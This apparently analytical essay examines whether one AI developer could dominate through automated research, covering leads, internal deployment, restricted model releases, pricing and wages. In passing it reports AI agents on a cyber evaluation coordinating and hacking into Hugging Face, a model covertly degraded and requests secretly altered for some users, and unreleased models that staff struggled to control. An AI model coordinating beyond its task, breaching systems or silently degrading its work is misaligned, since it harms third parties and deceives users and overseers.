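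More than one company is automating its work. OpenAI says that practically all parts of the company use AI assistance, and Google says that its staff use AI in almost all work involving code, technical design or research ideas. These statements are too vague to rank the companies, but they make it less likely that one company will automate its research while the others still work by hand. It is more likely that several companies will follow similar paths a few months apart, as the growth model assumes.

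Forecasts of AI progress vary widely. Chan and colleagues extrapolate METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, and tentatively forecast that AI will be able to complete projects lasting several months by mid-2028. In May 2026, Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. In August 2025, METR asked experts and forecasters with good records how likely the growth rate of effective compute (chips and software efficiency combined) was to triple by 2029. The experts' median answer was 20% and the forecasters' was 8%. Those answers are old by the standards of this field, but even a tripling in the pace of efficiency gains would raise the value of a three-month lead only from a factor of 1.3 to about 2.3, compared with 16 in the more dramatic case.

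### How quickly rivals catch up

So far, leads have been short. In June 2026, when AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code, Cotra observed that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of one another. Models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, were four months behind the best closed models, according to a May 2026 article by J. Edwards and L. Emberson that Chan and colleagues cite.

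At the ordinary pace of 3x a year, a four-month lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as efficient as its rival. If research became ten times faster and the lag stayed at four months, the ratio would be about 39. If the lag also became ten times shorter, the ratio would still be 1.4. Short lags today therefore don't show whether rivals could keep up, because that depends on whether copying speeds up along with research.

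Some kinds of copying probably wouldn't keep pace with self-improving AI. People change jobs and read papers at human speed, and when a company's AI does the research, its employees have fewer discoveries to take to a competitor. Distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a better one, is faster, but it works only if the rival can query the better model. One of the PhD students whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected developers to hold back their strongest models partly to prevent distillation.

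A rival could catch up even faster by stealing the leader's model weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model. It wouldn't have the leader's chips, and it would fall behind again unless it could also do its own research or steal the next version. But if the stolen model was good at AI research, the rival could use it to develop better systems.

Three of the 25 interviewees doubted that a developer could keep its advantage even if it tried, because of espionage, staff moving between companies, the difficulty of keeping secrets, and several companies discovering the same thing at once. Six raised the concentration of power as a concern. One former employee of a frontier company feared that the first to automate AI research would gain permanent control over the future of AI development. These views could both be right if progress were very fast, because a month's lead might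 then be enough, and a developer may be able to keep a secret for a month even if it can't keep it for a year.

Developers' claims about their own leads deserve some suspicion. In 2023, an Anthropic pitch deck for investors predicted that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". So far, that looks wrong, whether it meant that one company would pull away or that a group of leaders would. The three leaders have stayed close together, and open models are four months behind. The prediction concerns cycles after 2026, so it could still prove right, and some open models may keep up only by learning from the leaders' products. But Anthropic wrote the deck to raise money, and a company seeking money has a strong reason to say that early leaders will stay ahead.

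A more recent case involves a single skill. In March, Fortune (2026) reported on a leaked draft in which Anthropic described an unreleased model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and said it expected a wave of similar models to follow. By July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately on a cyber evaluation had coordinated and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This suggests that any lead Anthropic had in March was far from a monopoly on dangerous cyber skills by the summer. It doesn't show that OpenAI had caught up, since the two companies' systems weren't taking the same test.

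### Could progress come from many places at once?

Some researchers think the picture of one company racing away is mistaken. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), who all belong to a research team at Google, call the idea of a single mind improving itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong". They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of living and working together, such as larger primate groups, language, and later writing, law and bureaucracy. For example, a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand the economy, but the system he worked in could manage it. They expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents.

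They also found evidence in two AI models that reason step by step, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The models produced something like a debate, in which different viewpoints questioned and corrected one another. Nobody had trained them to do this, and the debates also appeared in similar models that developers had rewarded only for correct answers. Encouraging the debates improved accuracy on hard problems.

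This objection is reasonable against the idea of a single mind, but weaker against the idea of a single owner. A million AI agents that argue, specialise and check each other's work are a society in the sense Evans and colleagues mean, and they could all run in one company's data centres. The argument about power requires only that one company control a research community too good for outsiders to match.

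Burtsev's model makes the disagreement more precise by separating the improvements each laboratory gets from its own AI from those it gets by learning from other laboratories. In one scenario, three fairly closed laboratories share little, and the one with the strongest self-improvement loop gradually pulls away. In another, no laboratory's loop is strong enough to sustain itself, but improvements spread so readily among the laboratories that the whole field accelerates. The open group goes from human-level AI to much more capable AI in about 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for the closed group, despite putting in 20% less research effort. Burtsev chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so they aren't predictions. But the model shows that a leader could lose by cutting itself off if much of its progress depends on what others find.

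Evans and colleagues don't name a result that would prove them wrong, but one possible test would be a developer that stopped publishing, hired few people from rivals and kept its best system inside the company. If its lead then grew over several generations of systems, in ability and not just in months, and it had no more chips than its rivals, that would be strong evidence that one company's AI could replace the wider research community. If its progress slowed instead, or rivals kept matching it within a few months, the plural view would be much more plausible. Outsiders could run this test only if they could see what the company had built, and the company would have little reason to show them.

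## Would the leader sell its best system or keep it?

A developer that pulls ahead has to decide who else can use its best system. It can let anyone who pays use the system through a website or their own software, which is the usual practice today. It can sell access only to customers it chooses. Or it can keep the system for its own staff, who might use it to design the next system, plan the company's strategy or develop products. Using a system inside the company is called internal deployment. If nobody outside can use anything comparable, the company has exclusive access.

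A company can mix these options. Staff get a new model before customers do, so a developer could sell its older models to everyone while using the newest one to build the next. In the growth model, a two-month delay puts the newest system ahead of the one on sale by a factor of about 1.2 at today's pace, but about 6 if research runs ten times faster. At that speed, the delay could have nearly the same effect as keeping the best system exclusive, even if the company kept selling its older models.

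### Reasons to sell and reasons to keep

The most obvious reason to sell is money. OpenAI and Anthropic have together lost tens of billions of dollars building models, according to *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, an essay in the technology business newsletter Stratechery. A company in that position can't stop selling for long unless investors will pay for its chips.

Customers also supply data. Stratechery argues that real-world use is the most powerful way for a leading developer to improve its models, and cites an estimate that a $200 subscription buys $8,000 worth of use from Anthropic or $14,000 worth from OpenAI's coding product Codex. It takes these discounts as a sign that both companies want the data, though ordinary competition for customers could also explain them.

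Selling its best system could also earn the leader political goodwill. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, warned in an essay quoted by Stratechery that if a few models take all the value, "the political economy will simply not tolerate it". Microsoft has its own reasons to say so, since it could be one of the losers. But a developer that sells to nobody has few outside defenders, because it has no customers, such as hospitals and banks, that would miss it.

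Selling to chosen customers can be very profitable too. Noahpinion's *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money* points out that banks will pay a lot for AI as good as their attackers have, and that lawyers and traders may face the same pressure to match their opponents. A developer could act responsibly by selling only to defenders and still become rich.

A developer's main reasons to keep its best system are secrecy, scarce chips and the chance to compete with its own customers. If the system stays in-house, rivals can't train their own models on its outputs (distillation), and they may not even know how good it is. The developer can also use the chips for research instead of serving customers. And if the system can write better software than customers can, the developer might earn more by selling that software than by selling access to the system.

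### Who gets the profit?

Inventors often lose out to imitators. In 1986 the economist David Teece explained this by how easily others can copy an invention and who owns its complementary assets, the other things a firm needs to make money from it, such as factories, a sales force or a repair service. When copying is easy, the profit tends to go to whoever owns the complementary assets that are hard to obtain.

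One of Teece's examples is the CT scanner, which the British company EMI developed and brought to the United States in 1973. EMI was poorly equipped to provide the training and servicing that hospitals needed, and competitors such as General Electric were already good at both. EMI lost its lead within six years and was out of the business within eight.

AI models currently look fairly easy to copy, since open models are only a few months behind the best closed ones. Teece's argument so implies that developers will earn little from selling access alone, and a Stratechery essay reaches much the same view without citing him. So far, most of the money has gone to the makers of chips and memory. The essay predicts that it will later go to whoever owns the product that people work in, which gives developers a strong reason to replace the software companies that now buy their models.

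If rivals couldn't copy its lead, the developer could charge a lot for access and leave manufacturing and medicine to other companies. A drug company already has trial sites, a sales force and experience with regulators, which a developer that designed drugs in-house would have to build or hire. In software, AI can produce much of what a new entrant needs, so on Teece's reasoning a leader would be more tempted to keep its system and compete there than in medicine or manufacturing. His argument concerns profit, though, and an owner who wanted power might keep the system even at a loss.

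### An hour of computing power

An example with invented numbers shows when using chips for research is worth more than selling access to customers. Suppose a developer has 100 million chip-hours to allocate. Customers will pay $5 per hour, and what the developer learns from their use is worth another $1 per hour, so selling all the hours is worth $600 million. The comparison leaves out chips and electricity because they cost about the same for either use.

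If researchers use the hours instead, they finish the next system sooner. Research wins when

T × G > H × (p + d)

Here T is how many months sooner the next system arrives because of the extra chip-hours, and G is the extra profit the developer makes each month it has that system. H is the number of chip-hours, p is the price customers pay per hour, and d is the value of what the developer learns from them.

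If the next system would add $1 billion a month, the extra hours must bring it forward by at least about 18 days. If rivals have something nearly as good, it might add only $200 million a month, and the hours would have to save three months. If nobody else were close and it added $3 billion a month, six days would be enough. A company that is far ahead may therefore have more reason to use its chips for research than one with close rivals.

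Using chips for research is better for the company than using them to serve customers only if several conditions hold. Extra chips must speed up the research, which they won't do if staff are waiting for a training run or a safety test to finish. Rivals must not get the same benefit at the same time through leaks or copying. The company must be able to earn income from the new system, usually by eventually selling it or its products, and to pay its bills in the meantime.

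Automating research raises T, because the same chips can now run AI researchers as well as experiments. But it also raises p, since customers will pay more for an hour of a system that can do a skilled researcher's work. Other AI developers might pay the most, because they could use that hour to build better models. A leader that refuses to sell to them gives up that income to protect its lead.

The choice is rarely all or nothing. The first hours of chip time moved from serving customers to research are likely to do more good than the last, so a company that cared only about profit would divide its chips so that one more hour was worth the same in either use. It would stop selling altogether only if even the last hour of research were worth more than customers would pay for that hour.

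### Withholding a model because it can hack

The clearest case of a developer selling only to chosen customers began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced its new model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It didn't plan a general release because it didn't yet have safeguards that could block the most dangerous uses.

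In early June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. It wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. A week later, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), it began selling Fable 5 to anyone, with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology, and let a small group use Mythos 5 with some of those safeguards lifted. The public got a Mythos-level model for most kinds of work nine weeks after the April announcement.

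Security seems to be the main reason for the restricted launch. Simon Willison, an independent software developer who was shut out, called the risks credible and the delay a reasonable trade-off. The partners included Google, which both invests in Anthropic and competes with it. A company mainly interested in holding rivals back would be unlikely to have invited Google. Stratechery reports that cynics saw the warnings as marketing, but it accepts that the cautious launch was justified. Security can also overlap with other motives, since a restricted launch is good publicity and conserves chips when a new model is expensive to run.

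Anthropic didn't have full control over access either. On 12 June, the US government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had to switch both models off for every customer, and later restored them with the government's approval. The two-tier arrangement remains. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a version for vetted organisations that shares its underlying model with the more widely sold Fable 5.2 but differs in its safeguards.

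OpenAI set a similar limit in September 2026 on GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber risk under OpenAI's safety rules. It sold Astra widely, but the public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI said only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities. Here too, security is the more convincing explanation, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier and the restriction covered one dangerous skill rather than singling out competitors. The restriction still lets OpenAI decide which security teams can use the strongest tools.

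### Refusing to help competitors

Rivalry is much easier to see when a developer limits who can use its model to build another one. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and OpenAI has accused Elon Musk's company xAI of breaking OpenAI's terms while imposing similar ones itself. Such bans are hard to enforce because a student's request for help with training code looks much like a competitor's.

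Anthropic tried to build enforcement into Fable 5 itself. In a document published with the model and quoted in Willison (2026), the company said it would make Fable less effective when people asked for help building frontier language models. It would not tell users when this happened, and its methods included altering their requests. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It gave safety as its reason, arguing that recent models could speed up their own development and that other developers might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards.

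Researchers were furious, and Anthropic ended the secrecy. According to Stratechery, Fable now openly routes such requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Customers still get the best model for most work but a weaker one for building competitors to it, while Anthropic's own staff face no such limit.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison quotes, thought Anthropic had the safety logic backwards. He argued that if the aim is to slow self-improvement, the company with the best model should promise not to use it for frontier research and let everyone else have it. Howard doesn't want to slow self-improvement, but his point about consistency is good. Anthropic could reply that it trusts its own safeguards more than its rivals', and it may be right. But the policy protects its lead whatever the motive, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the real motive is safety.

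Two cases involving coding tools are more openly commercial. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of the direct access to Claude it sold to Windsurf, a coding tool that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Windsurf complained of getting less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, publicly explained that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of chips and wanted to save them for lasting customers. OpenAI's purchase fell through, another company bought Windsurf, and Claude returned to the product within weeks.

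The second case involves Cursor, a popular coding tool. SpaceX, which had merged with xAI, bought Cursor's maker in a deal that Shah and Kalia put at $60 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX aimed to compete with the coding products of Anthropic, OpenAI and others. OpenAI announced on 28 August 2026 that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and give it no new models before then (*Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, 2026).

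OpenAI said it couldn't trust SpaceX to keep to its terms, because Twitter had broken a contract after Musk bought it and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. It also said it had to be more careful about how people used Astra. It did not mention competition as a reason, but market analysts at IDC wrote in *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that the decision turned access to models into "a competitive instrument" and strengthened Codex. Both explanations are probably true, since a distrusted rival might learn from a model it can use.

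The cut was also limited, because programmers could still use supported OpenAI models inside Cursor by paying OpenAI directly. It mainly hurt Cursor as a reseller. Windsurf and Cursor could both still offer their users other companies' models. If only one AI developer had a system worth using, a similar decision could put a customer out of business.

### Keeping a model because it isn't safe to sell

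A developer might end up with exclusive access to its best system without planning to. In November 2026, Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They described unreleased models that were far more powerful than anything on sale and that staff had struggled to control in tests. Some people were discussing whether to use future frontier models only inside the companies, and others whether to train new ones at all.

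These sources are anonymous, and some may want to influence the debate they describe. Still, employees feared that executives would put profit before safety by releasing the models, so they evidently thought the commercial pressure was to sell. The people urging caution might be the ones who leave the company as the only user of its best system, although the argument about concentrated power usually assumes that a company would keep its best system out of greed.

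Mills reports the idea that the companies could keep their strongest models and give outsiders access through products for science, mathematics and business. Customers would get the results of the system's work but couldn't direct it freely, and the developer's staff would still have a better research tool than anyone else. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility covers its own use as well as what it releases. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases.

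### What outsiders can know

Most checks on AI products assume that the danger begins when customers get them. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) compares this with crash tests for cars, which make sense because cars mainly endanger the people who buy and use them. But a model that helps design its successor can matter a great deal before anyone buys it. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, examined internal deployment in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). It warned that companies might lose control of systems doing their research and that power could build up inside a company unnoticed.

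Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain why it would be hard for outsiders to notice that a company was keeping its best system. Users complain about a public model, researchers test it and journalists write about it, but almost none of this happens with an internal model. The internal model may also be able to do more than the public version. Companies often use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and they can let an internal system change their code or start training runs. A regulator who tested the public model could therefore misjudge what the company can do.

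The laws that Kwon and Casper examined don't close this gap. California's law and a similar one in New York require large developers to send officials a confidential summary every three months of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The summaries needn't include the underlying test results, and officials have no independent way to check them. Developers must also review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. Each company decides which changes to a model require a new disclosure, so it could retrain a model every day between reports without triggering one.

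A proposed federal law would have let officials demand code, training data and the model itself. But they would need to know which company to ask, and a company that never released its system might give them no reason to ask. European rules probably cover internal use, but Kwon and Casper find that detailed reports on a model's abilities are required only if the developer puts it on the market. The summaries required by the state laws cover catastrophic risk, so a developer could file every one honestly without mentioning that it was using its best model to plan its entry into a customer's business.

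The public has mostly learned about unreleased systems from leaks, anonymous staff, accidents and what companies choose to publish. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed an internal system called Model 2, which thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". Model 2 scored 62.8% on one of Anthropic's own tests, against 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026), which also says Anthropic hadn't finished its usual pre-release checks. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had no plan to release it.

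That gap was modest, and Anthropic disclosed it voluntarily. Three months later, Mills's sources described a much larger gap at both companies. Internal systems may have improved that quickly, or staff may have been talking about different models and skills. Outsiders can't tell which, because no independent group has published a comparison of the systems the companies use with the ones they sell.

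## How far could it control prices and jobs?

Suppose a company needs a long contract checked. The leading developer's AI can do it using $2 worth of chips and electricity. A rival's AI does the job equally well but uses $10 worth, and a person charges $100. As long as the rival will sell at cost, the leader can't charge more than $10. If the rival goes out of business, the leader can charge nearly $100, even though its own system hasn't improved.

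If the rival stays and the leader cuts its own cost to 20 cents, the leader's profit on each contract rises from about $8 to about $9.80, but it still can't charge more than $10. Power over prices depends on the customer's next-best option, so a developer with an excellent system and a close rival can have less of that power than one with a mediocre system and no rival.

The leader's work may also be better. If its checks catch mistakes that the rival's miss, and catching them is worth $15 per contract to the customer, the leader can charge up to $25. For each alternative, the limit is

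highest price = price of the alternative + extra value of the leader's work

and the alternative that gives the lowest figure sets the ceiling. A capability gap therefore raises prices only where customers have a use for it. A shop that wants a polite letter to a supplier gains almost nothing from a system that could also design a drug. A drug company might gain billions, and if no rival and no person could do the work, the ceiling is whatever the drug is worth to it.

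The rival also needs enough chips. If it can check only a thousand contracts a day, the next customer has to choose between the leader and a person, so the leader can charge up to $100. *Neural Network Effects*, a summary from the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET), counts the effort of learning a new system among the switching costs customers face. Some customers might therefore stay with the leader at $11 or $12.

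### The price of AI sets a ceiling on wages

The price of AI labour caps what people can earn for a task that AI does equally well, because an employer who can buy a contract check for $10 has no reason to pay a person more for the same result. If one company controls that price, it also controls the cap. If it charges $60 for the check, a person who used to charge $100 can still find work at $59, but if it charges $5, hardly anyone could live on what the work pays.

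This means that workers can be better off with a monopoly. A sole seller that charges $99 leaves pay almost where it was, while competition pushes the cap on pay down to $10 and then lower as rivals improve. Customers gain from the lower price, and the people who used to do the work lose. The worry about a sole seller is that it could choose the most a contract checker can earn, and set a different cap for each trade or country. No company could do this if several were competing.

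The person's $100 isn't fixed either. Contract checkers who are losing work might accept $70, and the sole seller then has to charge less than $70 to win the business. How low they will go depends on what else they can do for a living, which was Hale's point about the man who owns nothing. If nobody will do the work for less than $40, the seller can take all of it by charging $39.

Over a longer period, the ceiling can rise. Suppose the seller charges $30 for ten years. Hardly anyone trains to check contracts, and the few people who still can now charge $300. The ceiling has tripled from its original $100 without any change in the AI. A patient company might charge little at first for this reason. But a company that just wanted more customers would do the same, so outsiders would struggle to tell the two apart.

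The cap on pay applies to individual tasks, and most jobs contain several. If AI produces an architect's drawings in minutes, drawing will pay very little. But somebody still has to visit the site and persuade the planning officer, and a firm with ten times as many drawings may need more people to do that. 80,000 Hours accepts that human labour could become more valuable if tasks that only people can do hold up everything else, though it thinks this might be temporary.

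A sole seller also can't cap wages for work it lacks the chips to do. OpenAI's chips could do the work of about 20 million human researchers, by the estimate in the discussion of self-improvement. The world's labour force is well over three billion people, and 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that 20–30% are knowledge workers, or at least 600 million. The AI workers would go to the customers who pay most, so many contract checkers would keep their old wages. This limit might not last long, because the same chips could do the work of 540 million people after three years if software efficiency keeps tripling every year.

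### One model for many trades

Few companies have ever been able to set prices in many unrelated trades at once. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), the economist Anton Korinek and the technology policy researcher Jai Vipra explain why an AI developer might. They write about foundation models, large models that a developer trains once on huge amounts of data and then adapts to many uses. They say that the initial training is very expensive, adapting the model to each use costs less, and each task it then does costs little.

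This gives large sellers an advantage, which economists call economies of scale. Suppose training costs $1 billion and each task costs $2. A developer that sells 10 million tasks must charge an average of $102 to break even, while one that sells a billion tasks can charge $3. The rival in the contract example can therefore offer $10 only if it has enough customers to spread its training costs across, or investors who will cover its losses.

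AI developers also benefit from economies of scope, meaning it costs less for one company to make several products than for separate companies to make one each. Korinek and Vipra note that one model can copyedit, plan holidays, find errors in computer code and give health advice. An AI developer that dominates copyediting might therefore have a head start in health advice, which a publisher would not have.

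High training costs can also limit how many companies survive. As an invented example, if customers pay $100 billion a year more than it costs to run the models, and staying at the frontier costs each company $20 billion a year, the market can support five companies. If the frontier cost then triples while the $100 billion only doubles, the market can support three. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing power for frontier models had been roughly tripling each year. They think it is unclear whether costs or expected profits will grow faster.

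Korinek and Vipra ask whether AI will follow the path of online platforms. Many platform markets began with years of fierce competition and heavy losses, after which one or a few survivors could charge what they liked. This happened partly because a social network becomes more useful as more people join it. That effect is mostly absent for chatbots, which makes a single winner less likely. But a developer with the best internal model can also build the next model faster, an advantage social networks never had.

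Korinek and Vipra's forecast has a mixed record. The first draft of their paper, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), predicted a highly concentrated market with few companies. At the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. Fourteen months later, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4, and the leading companies' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. Korinek and Vipra compared this to Bertrand competition, the textbook case in which sellers of the same product undercut one another until the price falls to the cost of making one more unit.

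Selling every task at the cost of running the model could harm competition in the long run. A company that does this never recovers its training costs, so it has to raise prices, find other income or leave the market. Low prices today are good for customers, but they don't show how many sellers there will be in five years.

### Competing with customers

Economies of scope also give a developer a reason to enter its customers' businesses. Suppose a software company buys the leader's AI, adds features for lawyers and sells contract checks to law firms. The leader can launch a similar product and supply it with AI at the $2 cost, while the software company pays whatever the leader charges. Korinek and Vipra call this downstream vertical integration and point out that Google and Microsoft have already put AI into their own office software.

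A sole seller of AI doesn't always gain by driving the software company out. If law firms will pay $70 per check and the software company has $10 in other costs, the leader can charge it $60 for the AI and keep $58 after its own $2 cost. If the leader does everything itself, it collects $70, spends $12 and keeps the same $58. Economists have long used this argument against the assumption that a monopolist must gain by taking over the market it supplies.

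The argument fails if the leader can do the software company's part for less than $10, which seems likely when that part is mostly code. It also fails if the software company might later switch to a rival or start training its own models, because that gives the leader a reason to remove it. Customers don't always lose when this happens, since a combined company may charge less than two separate ones that each add a markup, as Korinek and Vipra note.

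A sole seller could also charge each customer a different price. Suppose a bank, an accountant and a corner shop each need one task done, which without the AI would cost the bank $400, the accountant $100 and the shop $20. If the seller has to charge everyone the same price, it earns the most by charging just under $400. Only the bank buys, and the seller earns about $398. If it can charge each customer just under what the task would otherwise cost them, all three buy and it earns about $514.

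Charging customers different prices, which economists call price discrimination, therefore lets the shop buy AI, but it leaves all three customers hardly better off than they were without AI. Price discrimination can also determine which competitors succeed, since a bank that pays twice as much for AI as the bank next door may lose business to its rival. Korinek and Vipra point to American public utility law, which requires similar customers to pay the same price for similar service. Such a rule would stop the developer from charging the bank more than its neighbour, but the developer could still charge both a high price.

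Self-preferencing is a less visible way to get a similar result. A developer that also runs a marketplace for AI products can show its own first, or give them lower prices or earlier access to new models. It can also favour particular customers. Korinek and Vipra note that OpenAI gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4, which put them ahead of their competitors. Restricted launches, such as Anthropic's for Mythos, can have the same side effect even when the reason is safety.

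If the leading developer has a close rival, a bad deal does a software company little damage, because the company can buy a similar model elsewhere, as Cursor and Windsurf could. But the leader can decide which of its customers stay in business when their nearest alternative is paying a person $100 for the same work.

### The airline comparison

Several economists instead expect AI to transform the economy while its makers earn very little. Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, wrote in the New York Times that "the leading edge of A.I. has become fiercely competitive". According to the Bretton Woods Committee's *I thought I understood AI Companies. I couldn’t have been more wrong*, which summarises his essay, he pointed to falling costs, open models and how easily customers can switch, and he thought the companies' profits were uncertain.

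The economics writer Noah Smith took a similar view in *The AI bust scenario that no one is talking about* (December 2025), which compared AI to solar power and airlines. Airlines are very useful and technologically advanced, but they compete so hard that passengers get most of the benefit. Likewise, in the contract example, if several rivals also get their cost down to $2, the price falls to about $2 and nobody can control it.

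In *The AI Bust Scenario That No One Is Talking About*, DeLong (2025) reposted Smith's essay, called this outcome the most likely and added a reason for it. Google, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Facebook don't want an AI company to come between them and their customers. If OpenAI or anyone else seemed close to dominating, these companies would give away good-enough substitutes, as Microsoft did with its browser to defeat Netscape in the 1990s.

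The Netscape comparison works only if the big companies can build a good enough substitute. Microsoft could make a decent browser, but a company two years behind in AI might not have a model worth giving away. These companies also have divided interests. By Korinek and Vipra's count, Microsoft had put close to $14 billion into OpenAI by late 2024, and Alphabet and Amazon had both invested in Anthropic. They would lose part of that money if free models destroyed their partners' profits.

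In *What if AI succeeds but OpenAI fails?*, Smith (2026) recounts a very different argument from current and former OpenAI staff. When he raised high costs and interchangeable products, they answered that neither would matter because OpenAI would reach AGI first. He compared this to Pascal's Wager, because it assumes that a company even one day ahead wins everything forever. The growth model supports his skepticism about a one-day lead. Even if research ran ten times faster than today, such a lead would make the leader only about 3% more efficient than its rival, though a lead of several months is harder to dismiss.

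By April 2026, Smith was less sure that AI would be a low-margin business. He wrote in Noahpinion that coding agents, AI systems that write whole programs on request, were bringing in a lot of money, mainly from businesses. Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to dominate, and Meta and xAI, which he had recently placed at or near the frontier, no longer seemed able to keep up. He also pointed to the security arms race mentioned earlier, in which banks have to match their attackers' AI.

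The first of these reasons is the weakest, because high revenue shows that customers want coding agents, not that they lack alternatives. A market with two leaders is more worrying, because two companies can avoid a price war more easily than ten can. But two can also compete hard, and Cotra still counted Google among the leaders two months later. The security argument is the most convincing, because the second-best system can be nearly worthless against an attacker who has the best one. That argument doesn't apply to much office work, which involves no attacker.

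Smith himself thought Google and Chinese developers might still catch up and drive down margins if progress slowed. The low-margin and monopoly views therefore differ mainly on whether a short lead can grow. If rivals stay a few months behind at today's pace, Furman is probably right about prices. But easy switching won't keep prices down if the gap widens until nobody else has a useful substitute.

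### What AI can't easily take over

Even a sole seller of AI would have much less power over some parts of the economy than others. Suppose a builder spends 15% of the cost of a house on design, quotes and accounts, and the rest on land, materials and people on site. Free AI would make the house at most 15% cheaper, and a sole seller couldn't charge the builder more than that 15%, because at a higher price the builder would go back to hiring office staff.

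The builder can hire office staff instead only while some are available. If it has let all of its own go, losing the AI might stop work on the whole site, and the threat of being cut off could be worth far more than 15%. A hospital spends only a small part of its budget on electricity but can't operate without it. A developer with modest power over prices could therefore have great power over anyone it threatened to stop supplying.

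Physical work protects many people from automation, at least until robots improve. Knowledge workers are a minority of the world's workforce, but they are paid much more than manual workers, and 80,000 Hours thinks automating cognitive work alone might earn AI companies tens of trillions of dollars a year. Plumbers' pay might hold up while accountants' pay collapses, though some accountants would then retrain as plumbers and compete with them for work.

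Licensing gives other workers some protection. If the law requires a doctor or an engineer to sign off on a decision, a hospital or builder can't replace that person just because AI does the analysis more cheaply. Korinek and Vipra see no strong economic reason to exempt AI from the licensing and liability rules that people face. The person who signs can still lose most of their influence over the decision. Nurses in some American hospitals can override a computer's assessment if a doctor approves, but they risk a penalty if the computer was right. Korinek and Vipra warn that this may lead nurses to follow the computer even when they know it's wrong.

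The protection that trust and local knowledge provide is harder to measure. A family may want a solicitor who will answer for mistakes in person, and a shop owner knows which customers pay late without having written it down. An AI system can learn some of this by working alongside people, so the protection is likely to weaken over time. It also depends on price, since a family that prefers a human solicitor at $500 may change its mind if the AI costs $5.

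New technology usually takes a long time to change how companies work. Smith gives the example of railways in the United States. The boom in railway lending collapsed in 1873, but the Sears catalogue, which used the railways to change how Americans shopped, didn't appear until 1888. AI is spreading faster. A 2024 survey that Smith cites found that 40% of people were already using it at work. But asking a chatbot for help with an email doesn't change how a company is organised.

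Slow adoption limits the leading developer's power most when its lead is short. If customers need three years to reorganize their work around AI and the leader is six months ahead, rivals will have comparable systems long before most customers depend on any of them. To make customers depend on it before rivals catch up, the leader would need either a longer lead or AI that could do much of the reorganizing itself. A system good enough to design its own successor might well be able to help a company install it, so past technologies may be a poor guide to how quickly companies would adopt this one.

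### How big are the leaders now?

OpenAI's revenue was running at close to $70 billion a year in September 2026, according to unnamed sources cited by Axios (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*). Anthropic's had passed $65 billion a year by the end of July, according to a single source cited by Reuters (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, 2026). Each company's revenue is roughly 0.06% of world output, which is about $110 trillion a year.

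Walmart has the largest revenue of any company, about $680 billion, or 0.6% of world output. As 80,000 Hours says, no company earns 1%. Even this comparison exaggerates how big companies are, because world output counts only the value that each business adds, whereas Walmart's revenue includes what it pays its suppliers. AI developers likewise pay much of their revenue to the companies that supply their chips and data centres.

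To reach 1%, OpenAI would have to grow about sixteenfold. Its revenue rose from an annual rate of $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, according to *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026). If it kept tripling every year from its present level, it would pass 1% in about two and a half years. Companies almost never keep up such a pace as they get large, so this is a poor forecast, but growth this fast means that the leaders' present size is only weak evidence of how big they could become.

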